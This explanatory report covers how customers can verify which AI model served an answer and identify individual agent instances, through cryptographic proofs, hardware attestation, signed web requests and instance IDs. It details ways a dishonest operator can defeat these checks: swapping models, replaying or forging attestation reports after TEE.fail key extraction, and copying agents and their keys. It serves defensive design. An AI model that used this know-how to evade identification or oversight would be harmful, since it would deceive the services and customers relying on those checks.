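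Song suggests that providers commit to every answer but prove only 1% of them, chosen at random afterward, to keep the computation manageable. Proving would then take about as much computation as serving the answers. A service that falsified 300 answers would have a 95% chance of having to prove at least one of them, but a single false answer would go unchecked 99% of the time. Hardware attestation is an alternative that takes much less computation, but it requires trust in the chip's maker.

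The system has not yet been shown to work on large closed models. A trial on a model with 4 billion weights used only six samples, too few for a useful guarantee. On a model with 30 billion weights, Song proved only separate steps. The weights were public, and nothing linked the proofs to the answer the customer received.

The security argument also depends on modeling a hash function's outputs as perfectly random and assuming that the method of opening commitments is sound. Song had a computer check hundreds of the supporting mathematical statements, but those checks don't cover whether the program implements them correctly. There is still no complete proof that the faster version hides the weights.

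### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof links an answer to a commitment, but anyone can make a commitment. A reseller could commit to a cheap model, falsely claim it is M, and give a valid proof for every answer. The customer therefore has to get the commitment from a source it trusts, such as M's developer.

For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published file. Customers of a closed model must trust the developer that the committed file is the model they know as M. Proving the model's size doesn't confirm that it is. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider fills a large model design with zeros or simple patterns so that running it takes very little computation. The provider's proofs are still valid because the hollow weights did produce the answers.

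*zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a partial remedy. The provider first commits to a set of weights, an auditor then chooses an evaluation, and the provider proves how the committed model scored. A good score on questions the provider couldn't foresee would make it very unlikely that the committed model lacks real ability, but a different model of similar ability could score just as well.

A behavioral test could narrow this down further, and a commitment would make the test harder to cheat. If every answer has to fit the same commitment, a reseller can't use M for the test questions alone. A customer could then fingerprint the committed model once and apply the result to later answers, much as *Trust from afar* proposed.

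The proof covers little of what the harness and its operator do. FlashProve-Next's commitment includes hidden prompts, so an operator can't secretly rewrite them. But the proof doesn't show that a search tool returned true results or that the harness acted on the model's answer. For example, a shopping assistant could receive a proven answer that recommends one product and then order another.

The marketplace's fraudster could also obtain a valid proof if M's provider supplies proofs to its customers. The fraudster would forward the marketplace's prompt and nonce to the provider, then return both the answer and the proof. The marketplace would learn that M wrote the answer, but not whether the company was connected to the visitor.

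## Can hardware vouch for the model?

In hardware attestation, the processor signs a statement about the software it has loaded, and the verifier trusts the chip maker to have built a processor that signs only true statements. This avoids the heavy computation that a cryptographic proof requires, because nobody has to prove the calculation.

The signature comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that even the operating system and the administrator's tools cannot read or change what runs inside it. On servers, the TEE usually holds a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the processor encrypts its memory. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

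### Attestation as a challenge-response test

When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of its initial contents, including the operating system's core and its settings. This hash is the measurement. A remote check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. Software inside the TEE passes the nonce to the processor and requests a report.
3. The processor puts the measurement and the nonce into the report and signs it with an attestation key that should never leave the hardware.
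4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to the chip maker's root key.
5. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and compares the measurement with a reference value.

*Arca* (2026) describes these checks for AMD processors. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that without them, a provider could alter the program before loading it, or run a different one, and a remote customer could not tell.

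The exchange resembles a login by digital signature, except that the chip holds the key and the signed message describes the software. If the software's hash matches the reference value, the customer knows which program started, but not whether it does what the provider claims. The program could include a rule that switches to a cheaper model at busy times, and its hash would still match if the reference value was computed from that same program. The customer therefore needs the source code and a reproducible build, so that anyone can compile the code and get the same hash. Otherwise the customer has to trust whoever chose the reference value.

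According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), cloud providers often give customers evidence about the hardware and the virtual machine's launch but reveal little about the code running inside it.

### Tying the answer to the weights

Even a complete launch measurement usually leaves out the model. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in TEEs, explains that its servers load the weights from disk after starting, so the processor never measures them. An approved server program could load any weights.

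Tinfoil closes this gap by putting a hash of the weights into the settings that the processor does measure. The server refuses to load weights that don't match. The company records the expected measurements in a public log that nobody can change without being detected, and Tinfoil (2026) reports that its customers can check the weights on every request.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes another method, in which the server program hashes the weights after loading them and adds the result to the attestation evidence. The processor doesn't check this hash, so the customer can trust it only because the processor has measured the program that calculated it and the customer has read that program's source.

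The answer also has to come from the machine that produced the report. A reseller could forward the customer's nonce to a genuine server running M, return the report, and then answer from a cheaper model elsewhere. To prevent this, the server program creates a key pair inside the TEE and includes the public key in the data the processor signs. The customer then opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the matching private key can complete. Engineers call this remote-attestation TLS, after TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted web connections.

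Suppose the approved server program has the measurement a91c and M's weights have the hash 3e07. (Real hashes are much longer.) The customer sends the nonce 5821, and the server creates a connection key, c4d2. The processor signs a report that contains a91c and a hash of the other three values. The customer calculates the same hash from the nonce, the published hash of M's weights and the key used for the connection. If everything matches, the approved program has loaded M and is at the other end of the connection. Leaving out any of the four values would let a dishonest provider cheat:

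| Value left out | What the provider could do |
|---|---|
| Nonce | Replay a report from a time when it did run M |
| Server program | Run a program that always gives 3e07 as the hash, whatever it has loaded |
| Weights | Run the approved program with a cheaper model |
| Connection key | Show a genuine server's report and answer from another machine |

Some services display attestation results without the last of these links. Cohere, a model developer, shows customers a green shield and the results of its hardware and software checks. It warns in its documentation that the display doesn't tie these results to the customer's own connection, so customers shouldn't treat it as proof of what served a particular request. *AEX* (2026) similarly classes TEE attestation as evidence about the running environment, and only indirect evidence about a particular answer unless the application links the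 two.

### Combining processor and GPU reports

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. Since its H100 generation, Nvidia has offered a confidential mode that encrypts data traveling between the GPU and the main processor. The GPU can also produce a signed report. In the check *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the GPU signs its measurements together with a nonce, and the verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia. The verifier then downloads Nvidia's reference values for that driver and firmware and compares them with the measurements.

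A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is in confidential mode with the expected firmware, but doesn't identify the weights. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing*, which documents a network that runs AI models on such GPUs, lists checking the model as a separate requirement. Intel also cautions that a GPU alone is not a complete trusted execution environment. The GPU depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor to establish trust in it and send it data.

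The verifier therefore needs both reports and must confirm that they come from the same machine. Otherwise a provider could pair a report from its own processor with one from somebody else's GPU. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's report inside the data that the main processor signs. *C8s* (2026) also combines the two reports, and its verifier checks them together.

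Nesting the reports works only if the main processor's signature is trustworthy. The measured software is supposed to request a report from the GPU attached to its own machine. Someone who can forge the processor's signature can skip that software and insert a genuine report from any GPU.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran language models with confidential computing switched on and off, using a single server with eight B200 GPUs, the generation after the H100. With suitable settings, confidential computing reduced tokens produced per second by about 1% to 3%. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, because dividing a model among more GPUs means encrypting more traffic between them.

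Standard software did much worse, with losses of 30% to 40%. Much of the delay came from the main processor's instructions to the GPU, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation, which added about 2.3 milliseconds (185 × 12.3 microseconds) to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Output fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179. Sending the instructions in bundles removes most of this delay. In other tests, the GPU also had to wait while each new token was copied back to the main processor, and software patches fixed that.

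The loss also depends on the length of the answer. On eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 14% with 256-token answers and about 3% with 2,048-token answers. Reading the prompt requires a lot of encrypted communication among the GPUs, which takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection withstands attack. They also didn't measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes, but a busy service can spread that time over many answers. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured throughput losses of 4% to 8% on the older H100. Models running on protected CPUs without a GPU lost under 10% of their throughput and took up to 20% longer per token.

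At these prices, a provider can afford to protect every answer, not just a sample.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company showed in *TEE.fail* that attestation depends heavily on physical security. They obtained attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with Intel's highest trust status, using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

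With those keys, the researchers could sign a report for any software on any computer. They ran AI workloads without protection and still passed Nvidia's GPU attestation by using a genuine GPU report from a different computer. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. An attacker who extracted a service's connection key this way could impersonate the service even if its attestation report was genuine.

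The attack is possible because the processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data stored in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's older TEEs for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and the newer design raised this to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

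Neither chip maker treats this as a flaw it has to fix. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain out of scope, and AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, are supposed to protect against.

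The chip makers' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears remote intruders or other tenants. It is much less help to a customer who suspects a reseller of substituting a cheaper model, because a reseller that owns the servers has the physical access the attack requires.

### Who can reach the machine

The danger also extends beyond services that own their servers. A reseller that rents its servers could buy one machine, obtain its key and use that key to sign false reports about the others. An ordinary report doesn't show where the machine is. As Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, puts it, an attestation looks identical whether the machine is in a large data center or a garage. What matters to the verifier is therefore who could have had physical access to any machine whose signature it accepts:

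| Machines the verifier accepts | How TEE.fail affects the check |
|---|---|
| Any machine with a genuine chip | A dishonest service could forge reports with a key from a server it bought |
| Servers owned by the service under suspicion | The suspect can carry out the attack itself |
| Identified servers in a trusted company's data center | An outsider would need access to the building or help from staff |
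| The verifier's own guarded servers | Physical attack is a small concern, and attestation still helps detect altered software |

Whether a customer can recognize a trusted company's servers depends on the cloud provider. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares the three largest. Reports from Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines carried no Google signature to show where the machines ran. Anyone could run Google's published firmware on a private server and get a report that looked the same, although Google was reportedly working on a fix. Microsoft's Azure signs for its own machines, but the hardware measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software that customers can't match to its published source. Amazon's Nitro system signs everything with Amazon's own key and has no encrypted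 memory, so customers have to trust Amazon completely.

The review found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled which operators could join or began doing so afterward. None would admit a machine based on a valid report alone. The network described in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* also requires each machine to keep the same internet address, which makes it harder to move a protected machine elsewhere but doesn't show who can open its case.

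Engineers have proposed two ways to prove where a machine is or who owns it. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) combine the processor's report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip in the data center's machine. This is meant to show that both came from the same physical computer, which makes it harder to use a report from a different one. They built a working version on Intel servers in Google's cloud. An industry alliance of the same name has adopted the idea, but the review found that it still relied on human witnesses to inspect the hardware.

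Intel's approach is a signed statement of who owns a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposed a format for it in July. Suppose a cloud company signs a statement that it owns machine 77. A customer who receives a report from machine 77 can check this statement to learn who owns the machine. An impostor who obtains a key from a private server, machine 12, has no such statement from the cloud company, so the customer rejects reports from machine 12.

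The endorsement identifies whose physical security the customer is relying on, but it doesn't prevent the attack on machine 77. It can also become outdated if the machine is sold, and the proposed format has no way to revoke it. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods, though Intel's software defaults to five years. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's support forum, announced a first version of the tools that can extract machine identifiers but not yet generate the signed statements. The review found no equivalent for AMD.

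### Prompts, tools and closed models

Even with a genuine report from a well-guarded machine, the model may not behave as the customer expects. The same weights, with the same hash, can recommend the cheapest product under one system prompt and the operator's own brand under another.

A provider can include the system prompt in the evidence. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and then signs a statement for each answer. The statement ties the weights, the inputs, a fixed system prompt and the output to the verifier's nonce. A customer who has approved the prompt can detect any later change to it. But if the operator keeps the prompt secret, the customer can use its hash to check only whether it has changed, not what it contains.

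Tools raise a similar problem. If the whole harness runs inside the TEE, its measurement can show which tools the model may use and how the program handles their results, but not whether those results are true. If only the model runs inside the TEE, the operator can change the harness without affecting the attestation report.

With a closed model, the customer again depends on the developer to publish M's hash, or at least confirm it, and to update it with every new version. A customer who suspects the developer itself of quietly changing the model would notice a new hash, but couldn't tell from it how the model had changed.

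An auditor can provide some of the missing information without seeing the weights. *Attestable Audit* proposes running an auditing program inside its own TEE, where it tests the secret weights and issues a certificate that links their hash to the results. A customer could learn, for example, how well the model with the hash 3e07 resists hidden instructions in web pages. *PAL\*M* (2026) also proves properties of large models to a verifier, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. Like a proven test score, an audit certificate doesn't identify the model, so the customer still needs the developer to say that 3e07 is M.

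In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes joining these pieces into one chain. The developer signs a hash of the weights. A deployment record then links that hash to a hardware report and a public key, and the service signs each answer with the matching private key. The signed data include a hash of the answer, a timestamp and a single-use number. They can also include a hash of the customer's prompt, so a customer who puts a random value in the prompt can check that the answer is fresh.

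The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that any individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It is not a standard, and this version had an expiry date of October 2, 2026. Its procedure for checking the full chain covers the signatures and hashes but doesn't list a check of the hardware report. The draft also doesn't require that report to cover the signing key. Without both safeguards, a dishonest service could attach a genuine report to its deployment record while keeping the key on an unprotected machine and using it to sign answers from any model.

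Hardware attestation of M alone changes little for the marketplace, because the fraudster can still rent M from an attested service. The marketplace would learn more if the whole shopping assistant ran inside a TEE and the attestation report covered the key the assistant uses to connect to the marketplace. But if the assistant's software is available to others, the fraudster can run an exact copy on another genuine machine. Both copies will have the same measurement, so the marketplace also needs a way to recognize the company's own copy.

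## Can a signing key identify one running copy?

The company can give its shopping assistant a private key, and the marketplace can check signatures made with it. A fraudster who rents the same model can't produce those signatures without the key. Several systems of this kind came into use in 2025 and 2026, but most identify a company or a service rather than one running copy.

### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing web requests. Cloudflare, which provides security for many websites, proposed it in May 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. No outside authority issues the credential. The agent's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key on its own website. A signed request then works as follows:

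1. The agent's software signs the name of the site it is visiting, the web address of its public key, and the times at which the signature starts and stops being valid.
2. It sends the signature along with the request.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.

The current draft of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) treats the key's web address as the agent's identity. A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. But if the marketplace already knows the company's address, the check excludes a fraudster who only fills in the company's name.

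The agent normally signs without waiting for a nonce, so an ordinary signed request is not a full challenge-response test. The signature is only required to cover the site, not the specific page or message. Until the signature expires, someone who intercepted a request for a product page could reuse it in a request to change the delivery address. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. An agent can also sign the exact page and a hash of the message. A site that wants a fresh answer can refuse the request and ask for a signature that covers a nonce from the site.

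The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group for the protocol in October 2025. The group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026, according to the draft's official IETF record, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). It is not yet a finished standard, but companies already use it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests and that Google signs some of its agent's requests. Google still advises sites to rely mainly on checking network addresses. Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around October 12, but few were signed by the end of the month, according to Rijo.

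The signer is often a platform that many customers share. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* uses "signed agents" for agents that individual users direct, and the browsing platform they run on signs for them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) describes Amazon's browsing service, which creates the credentials and signs automatically. As of September 2026, that service used one key for all its customers, and separate keys for each customer were still planned. If the company's assistant ran on it, a fraudster could rent the service too and send requests with an equally valid signature.

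### Payment networks, agent cards and workloads

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on Web Bot Auth but adds an authority that approves agents. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that agents register with Visa, which keeps their public keys in its own directory. The agent signs the merchant's site and page, a validity period, a nonce and a label for either browsing or paying. Cloudflare can check these for the merchant and reject a recently used nonce. Because the agent chooses the nonce, this check prevents replay without a challenge from the merchant.

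According to VentureBeat, a request can also carry payment details and data about whether the shopper already has an account with the merchant. A valid signature shows that the request came from the holder of a key registered to a "Visa-approved" agent, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* calls it. The merchant still has to trust Visa's approval process.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, lets agents find and contact one another. Each operator publishes an agent card, a file that describes what its agent can do and how to reach it. The operator can also sign the card. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the signature protects the card from alteration, while the protocol leaves decisions about identity and permission to other systems. An operator could therefore put a valid signature on a card that misdescribes its agent.

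SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs inside an organization's computer systems, comes closest to naming one running copy. The organization's trusted authority checks properties of a running process, such as its host machine, and signs a short-lived certificate for it. Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature way to authenticate agents and note that it can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of the same agent. But as Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, the certificate identifies the process or its container (the isolated package it runs in), not the model's weights. An outside marketplace also needs a reason to trust the authority that signed the certificate. Another IETF group, WIMSE, is working on signed requests between such processes, and Sheffer (2026) announced a new version of its draft in April.

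Government standards are less advanced. By April 2026, NIST's cybersecurity center had published a concept paper with five focus areas but no guidance on implementation, according to Otsuka and colleagues. A separate US initiative on standards for AI agents had begun in February.

Participants at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco late in the year were still debating the difference between a program and one copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that they discussed how OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act for a person on another service, has not always distinguished the two. The distinction becomes more pressing when an agent creates a subagent, because the service has to decide which of them it needs to know about.

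### A valid signature from a different model

In all of these systems, the software around the model (the harness) holds the key. Suppose the company's assistant runs model M on Monday, and on Tuesday the operator replaces M with a cheaper model, N, and changes nothing else. The harness signs Tuesday's requests with the same key, and every signature is still valid.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested this in a simulated network of organizations whose agents worked together. Checking keys and certificates never stopped an agent with a swapped model, but also comparing the running model with an approved one stopped it every time. A check also stopped every attack that altered the system prompt. Without one, the attack failed only 27% of the time, when the model itself refused to follow the prompt.

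These perfect scores came from a simulation that ran as a single process, which let the checking software look directly at the agent's model and prompt. Over the internet, a dishonest operator could report the approved model while running another. The trial therefore shows that a verifier needs evidence about the model as well as the signature, but it doesn't show that a remote verifier can get that evidence. The operator would have to supply something like a hardware report or a proof of the computation.

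### What an instance ID would contain

Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each instance should have an ID of its own. The ID would consist of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any facts that might help someone deal with the instance. The ID for one session of the shopping assistant might look like this:

| Part of the ID | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 7c19 |
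| Behavior | One earlier complaint about a wrong order |
| Properties | Runs M, with a link to M's safety tests |
| Context | The system prompt and any outside memory |
| Relationships | Created by instance 52d0, and has created two others |

An attribute can apply to a single instance, to all of one user's instances or to every instance of a system. It could also be visible only to some parties. For example, a marketplace might see the safety tests, while only a government agency could see the user's name.

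With such IDs, a service could block one misbehaving instance without blocking the rest. Linking the IDs of related instances would also help investigators. If someone told an instance to run an influence campaign, it might create a descendant for each person it targeted, and investigators could trace these descendants back to the original instance.

To rely on an ID, the recipient needs to know that nobody altered it, that the claimed author wrote it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. The recipient also has to trust the author, who may have made mistakes. Signatures can deal with alteration and false authorship, but instance spoofing, where the wrong instance presents a genuine ID, is harder to prevent. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials, mainly in high-stakes settings such as financial transactions. They do not settle how IDs would work when people run models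 on their own computers.

### When someone copies the instance and its key

Suppose instance 7c19 has its own private key, and someone copies the whole running program, including its memory and that key. The marketplace sends the nonce 7316, and both copies sign it correctly. With Ed25519, the signature method in Lohe and Allen's example, the same key and message always produce the same signature, so the two answers are identical, and sending more nonces would not reveal a difference.

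A non-exportable key identifies the security chip that holds it, not the process that uses it. The key can't leave the chip, so a copy of the agent on another machine can't sign by itself. But an operator can let that copy use the chip over a network, and two copies on the same machine can both send the chip nonces to sign. The operator also has to enroll a new key whenever the agent moves to another machine.

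A counter that only increases can expose some copies. The agent adds a number to each message it signs and raises it by one every time, and the verifier accepts only numbers higher than the last. Suppose the agent had reached 41 when someone copied it, and the copy visits the marketplace first:

| Visitor | Number signed | Last number accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 42 | 41 | Accepted |
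| Copy | 43 | 42 | Accepted |
| Copy | 44 | 43 | Accepted |
| Original | 42 | 44 | Rejected |

The marketplace can't detect the duplication until both copies have used the key. Even then, it can't identify the original, and in this case it has locked the original out. If the copy and the original visit different sites, each site receives a normal sequence, and the conflict shows up only if the sites compare records. Cooperating copies can also avoid conflicts by agreeing on which of them uses each number.

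If the counter is inside the chip, two copies on that machine receive 42 and 43 in turn, and no conflict appears. The counter is more useful for detecting old backups. If an agent restored from yesterday's backup expects 41 but the chip has reached 60, the agent's memory is out of date.

Central revocation limits the damage once someone has discovered the copy. A registry tells verifiers to stop accepting the key, which disables both running copies, and the operator then decides which one gets a new key. How quickly this works depends on how long verifiers keep old information. Web Bot Auth has no revocation, so an operator can only remove the key from its website. Sites may continue to accept the key until their stored version expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. *Verifiable Identity Claims and Delegation Model (VICDM)* (Jovancevic, 2026), an individual draft that expired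 in the fall of 2026, proposed publishing keys in the domain name system, the internet's directory of site names, and having sites discard stored keys after five minutes.

### What identity should survive a change

Agents also change for legitimate reasons, and existing systems differ on which changes create a new agent. In Web Bot Auth, the identity is a web address, so it survives a restart, a new key and a new model. Nguyen and Husain's system derives the agent's identifier from its public key, so a new key creates a new agent, but a new model doesn't. Chan and colleagues treat even regenerating a chatbot's last answer as creating a new instance.

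No challenge can settle this, because the right answer depends on why the verifier wants to know. An aircraft keeps its tail number when mechanics replace an engine, and the maintenance record shows the replacement. An agent could similarly keep one identifier while some of the facts attached to it lapse. A reasonable set of rules might be:

| Change | What should carry over | What should need a new check |
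|---|---|---|
| Restart with the same model and memory | The agent's permissions and history | Any evidence that only covered the old process |
| Model upgrade | The operator's responsibility and the customer's account | Safety tests and behavioral fingerprints |
| Memory moved to another agent | A record of where the memory came from | The old agent's permissions and reputation |
| Deliberate fork | A link to the common ancestor and its history | How the copies divide the agent's permissions |

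The fork matters most when money is involved. If a customer lets an assistant spend $500 and it forks into two copies that each keep the full limit, together they can spend $1,000. The operator can give each copy $250, or make both draw on one central balance. A central balance keeps the limit at $500 however many copies there are, but each copy must then contact whoever keeps the balance for every purchase.

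Memory transfer carries a different risk, because the second agent may know everything the first learned about a customer, including passwords and order numbers. A verifier that tested the second agent with questions about earlier conversations would mistake it for the first, although the customer may never have authorized the second agent to act.

### Treating the program as the identity

Two research projects have tried to connect the credential to the computation itself. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, treat an agent's program as the counterpart of a fingerprint. Their system, BAID, works in four steps:

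1. The owner proves their legal identity to an approved institution and registers on a blockchain, a shared public record that nobody can easily alter. The record doesn't reveal the owner's name.
2. The owner registers the agent under a commitment to its program.
3. To identify itself, the agent runs the program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a proof of what a program did. The proof shows that the registered program ran and that it checked the operator's biometric data, without revealing that data.
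4. The agent also presents a signed credential that lists what the owner allows it to do.

This goes further than a key, because an operator who replaces the registered program can't produce a valid proof. Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that checking a proof takes milliseconds, not counting the slower step of producing it.

The commitment identifies a model only if it covers the weights. If the program calls M over the internet, the commitment can cover the instruction to call M, but the agent needs other evidence that M answered. Similarly, the biometric proof alone can show that the program's input matched the owner's face, but not that a camera had just recorded the owner. BAID therefore requires trust in the sensor as well as in the institution that verified the owner.

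BAID doesn't solve the copying problem either. Two copies of a program have the same commitment, and an owner who starts both can produce valid proofs for both. The identity also changes with every software update, so the owner would have to register each new version and link it to the old one.

### Deriving the weights from the key

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, connects key and model more directly by calculating the model's weights from the agent's private key. The agent is a small neural network with five inputs, 16 internal units and five outputs. Each internal unit also receives the previous values of all 16, so the network has (5 × 16) + (16 × 16) + (16 × 5) = 416 weights. The system works as follows:

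1. A standard function expands the 32-byte private key into the 416 weights. The same key always gives the same weights.
2. When the agent starts, it publishes a hash of the weights on a blockchain, with a zero-knowledge proof that the weights came from its key.
3. Whenever the agent takes a step, it proves that it used weights with that hash. It also signs its new state, which is linked to the previous one.

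The blockchain rejects a step made with other weights, so the operator can't keep the key and quietly replace the network. Suzuki ran the agent for 2.36 days on a test version of the Solana blockchain. The host computer had to resume the agent twice, but the blockchain rejected none of its steps. In a separate test, the blockchain rejected substituted weights. Suzuki reports that the cost of checking each step stayed within a fixed bound. Suzuki scripted all the attacks in the trial, so it doesn't show how the system would fare against an independent attacker.

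The guarantee depends on sound proof systems, an honest one-time setup, secure hash and signature methods, and nobody stealing the key. The operator can still stop the agent or take control of it.

This approach doesn't work for an ordinary language model. Suzuki's weights are effectively random numbers fixed by the key, and they never change. A language model gets its abilities from training, which adjusts the weights to fit data, and there is no known way to make a chosen key produce useful trained weights. A model with 8 billion weights is also about 19 million times as large as Suzuki's.

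Deriving weights from the key also makes them easier to copy, because anyone who steals the 32 bytes can recreate the whole network. In Suzuki's trial, agents with different keys came to behave differently, while two with the same key behaved identically. The linked states on the blockchain work like a counter that every verifier can see. If two copies try to take the next step, the blockchain accepts only one. But a copy that acts while the original is idle still looks like the original.

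### What a verifier needs besides the test

A correct signature is useful only if the verifier knows whose key it is and what that party may do. Nguyen and Husain's simulation gives an idea of how much the surrounding checks matter. Some attacks failed even without a check, because the agent's own model refused to cooperate:

| Attack | Check added | Stopped before | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
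| Certificate from an unknown authority | Is the issuer on the trusted list? | 56% | 100% |
| Certificate from an authority that vouches for another organization | Does the issuer belong to the organization named? | 75% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | Is the certificate still valid? | 54% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organization | Has anyone revoked the partner? | 37% | 93% |

These, together with checks on the agents' models, prompts and actions, raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84% and added about 174 microseconds per request. The percentages depend on the attacks the researchers chose, and the simulation sent no signatures over a real network.

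Enrollment connects a key to a responsible party. Web Bot Auth requires only control of a web address, so a fraudster can register an address that looks like the company's and publish a valid key there. Visa's registration adds a review by a party that merchants already know. Lin and colleagues argue that a person or organization must be responsible for every agent, because an AI system has no legal standing.

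Delegation shows what that party has allowed. In the marketplace example, the company's signature shows that its assistant sent the request, but the marketplace also needs evidence that the customer who placed the order wants a new address. The customer could sign a permission that names the assistant, the order and an end date. If the assistant hands part of the job to a subagent, it should pass on narrower permissions. An assistant with a $200 limit could allow a subagent to spend $50, but not $300. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one such step well but not a chain of them. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Bormann and others, 2026) proposes tying each OAuth permission to the agent's key, so that a thief would need both. The proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed.

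An expiry date ends a permission even if everyone has forgotten about it, but a permission that becomes dangerous before then has to be revoked. The customer may want to revoke the assistant's permission without disabling the company's key for all its other customers, so the permission and the key need separate records.

A log lets an investigator find out later which agent did what. Nguyen and Husain's system signs each entry and uses a hash to link it to the previous entry, so a later deletion breaks the chain. Each entry also names the model that acted. A log can still be incomplete if the operator never recorded an action, so a marketplace that expects disputes should keep its own copy of each signed request.

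### The case for anonymous agents

Identifying agents can expose the people who use them. Flanagan's examples are agents that look for affordable housing, manage a medical condition or search for a new job without the current employer's knowledge. Browsing history shows which airline sites a person visited, but an agent's requests might also show that they need a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview. If every site received the same identifier, the sites could combine their records into a detailed profile.

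Many services don't need to know which running copy they are dealing with. A site can limit how many pages a visitor loads without knowing who sent it, and Cloudflare argues that what visitors do matters more than whether they are humans or bots. Chan and colleagues want services to stay open to instances without IDs, though perhaps with lower limits. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated, human or trying to hide. Jovancevic would let agents stay anonymous but treat an agent that gives a name it can't prove as less trustworthy than one that gives no name.

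Anonymity also protects abusers, who can return under a new name after a site blocks them. Blocking everyone on the same platform is a poor alternative because it also turns away what Cloudflare describes as honest users who just want to order pizza. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a compromise, a pseudonymous "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. Sites that receive the same ID can still link the account's visits, so the ID protects privacy better if each site receives a different one.

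Anonymous credentials are meant to prevent that linking. A trusted issuer gives a user tokens, and the agent spends one to show that someone has vouched for it. PACT, one such scheme, is meant to tell a site that a visitor is welcome without revealing the user's identity, which other sites they have visited or who vouched for them (TechSpot, June 2026). The issuer can limit abuse by capping the number of tokens, but then everyone depends on the issuer. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare describes this as a choice of two out of three properties: decentralized, anonymous and accountable.

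An agent can use different credentials for different tasks. It might browse the marketplace's catalog with an anonymous token and show the customer's signed permission only when it asks to change the delivery address. Even then, the marketplace only has to confirm that the permission comes from the account that placed the order, and the company that runs the assistant doesn't need to share the customer's identity with any other site.
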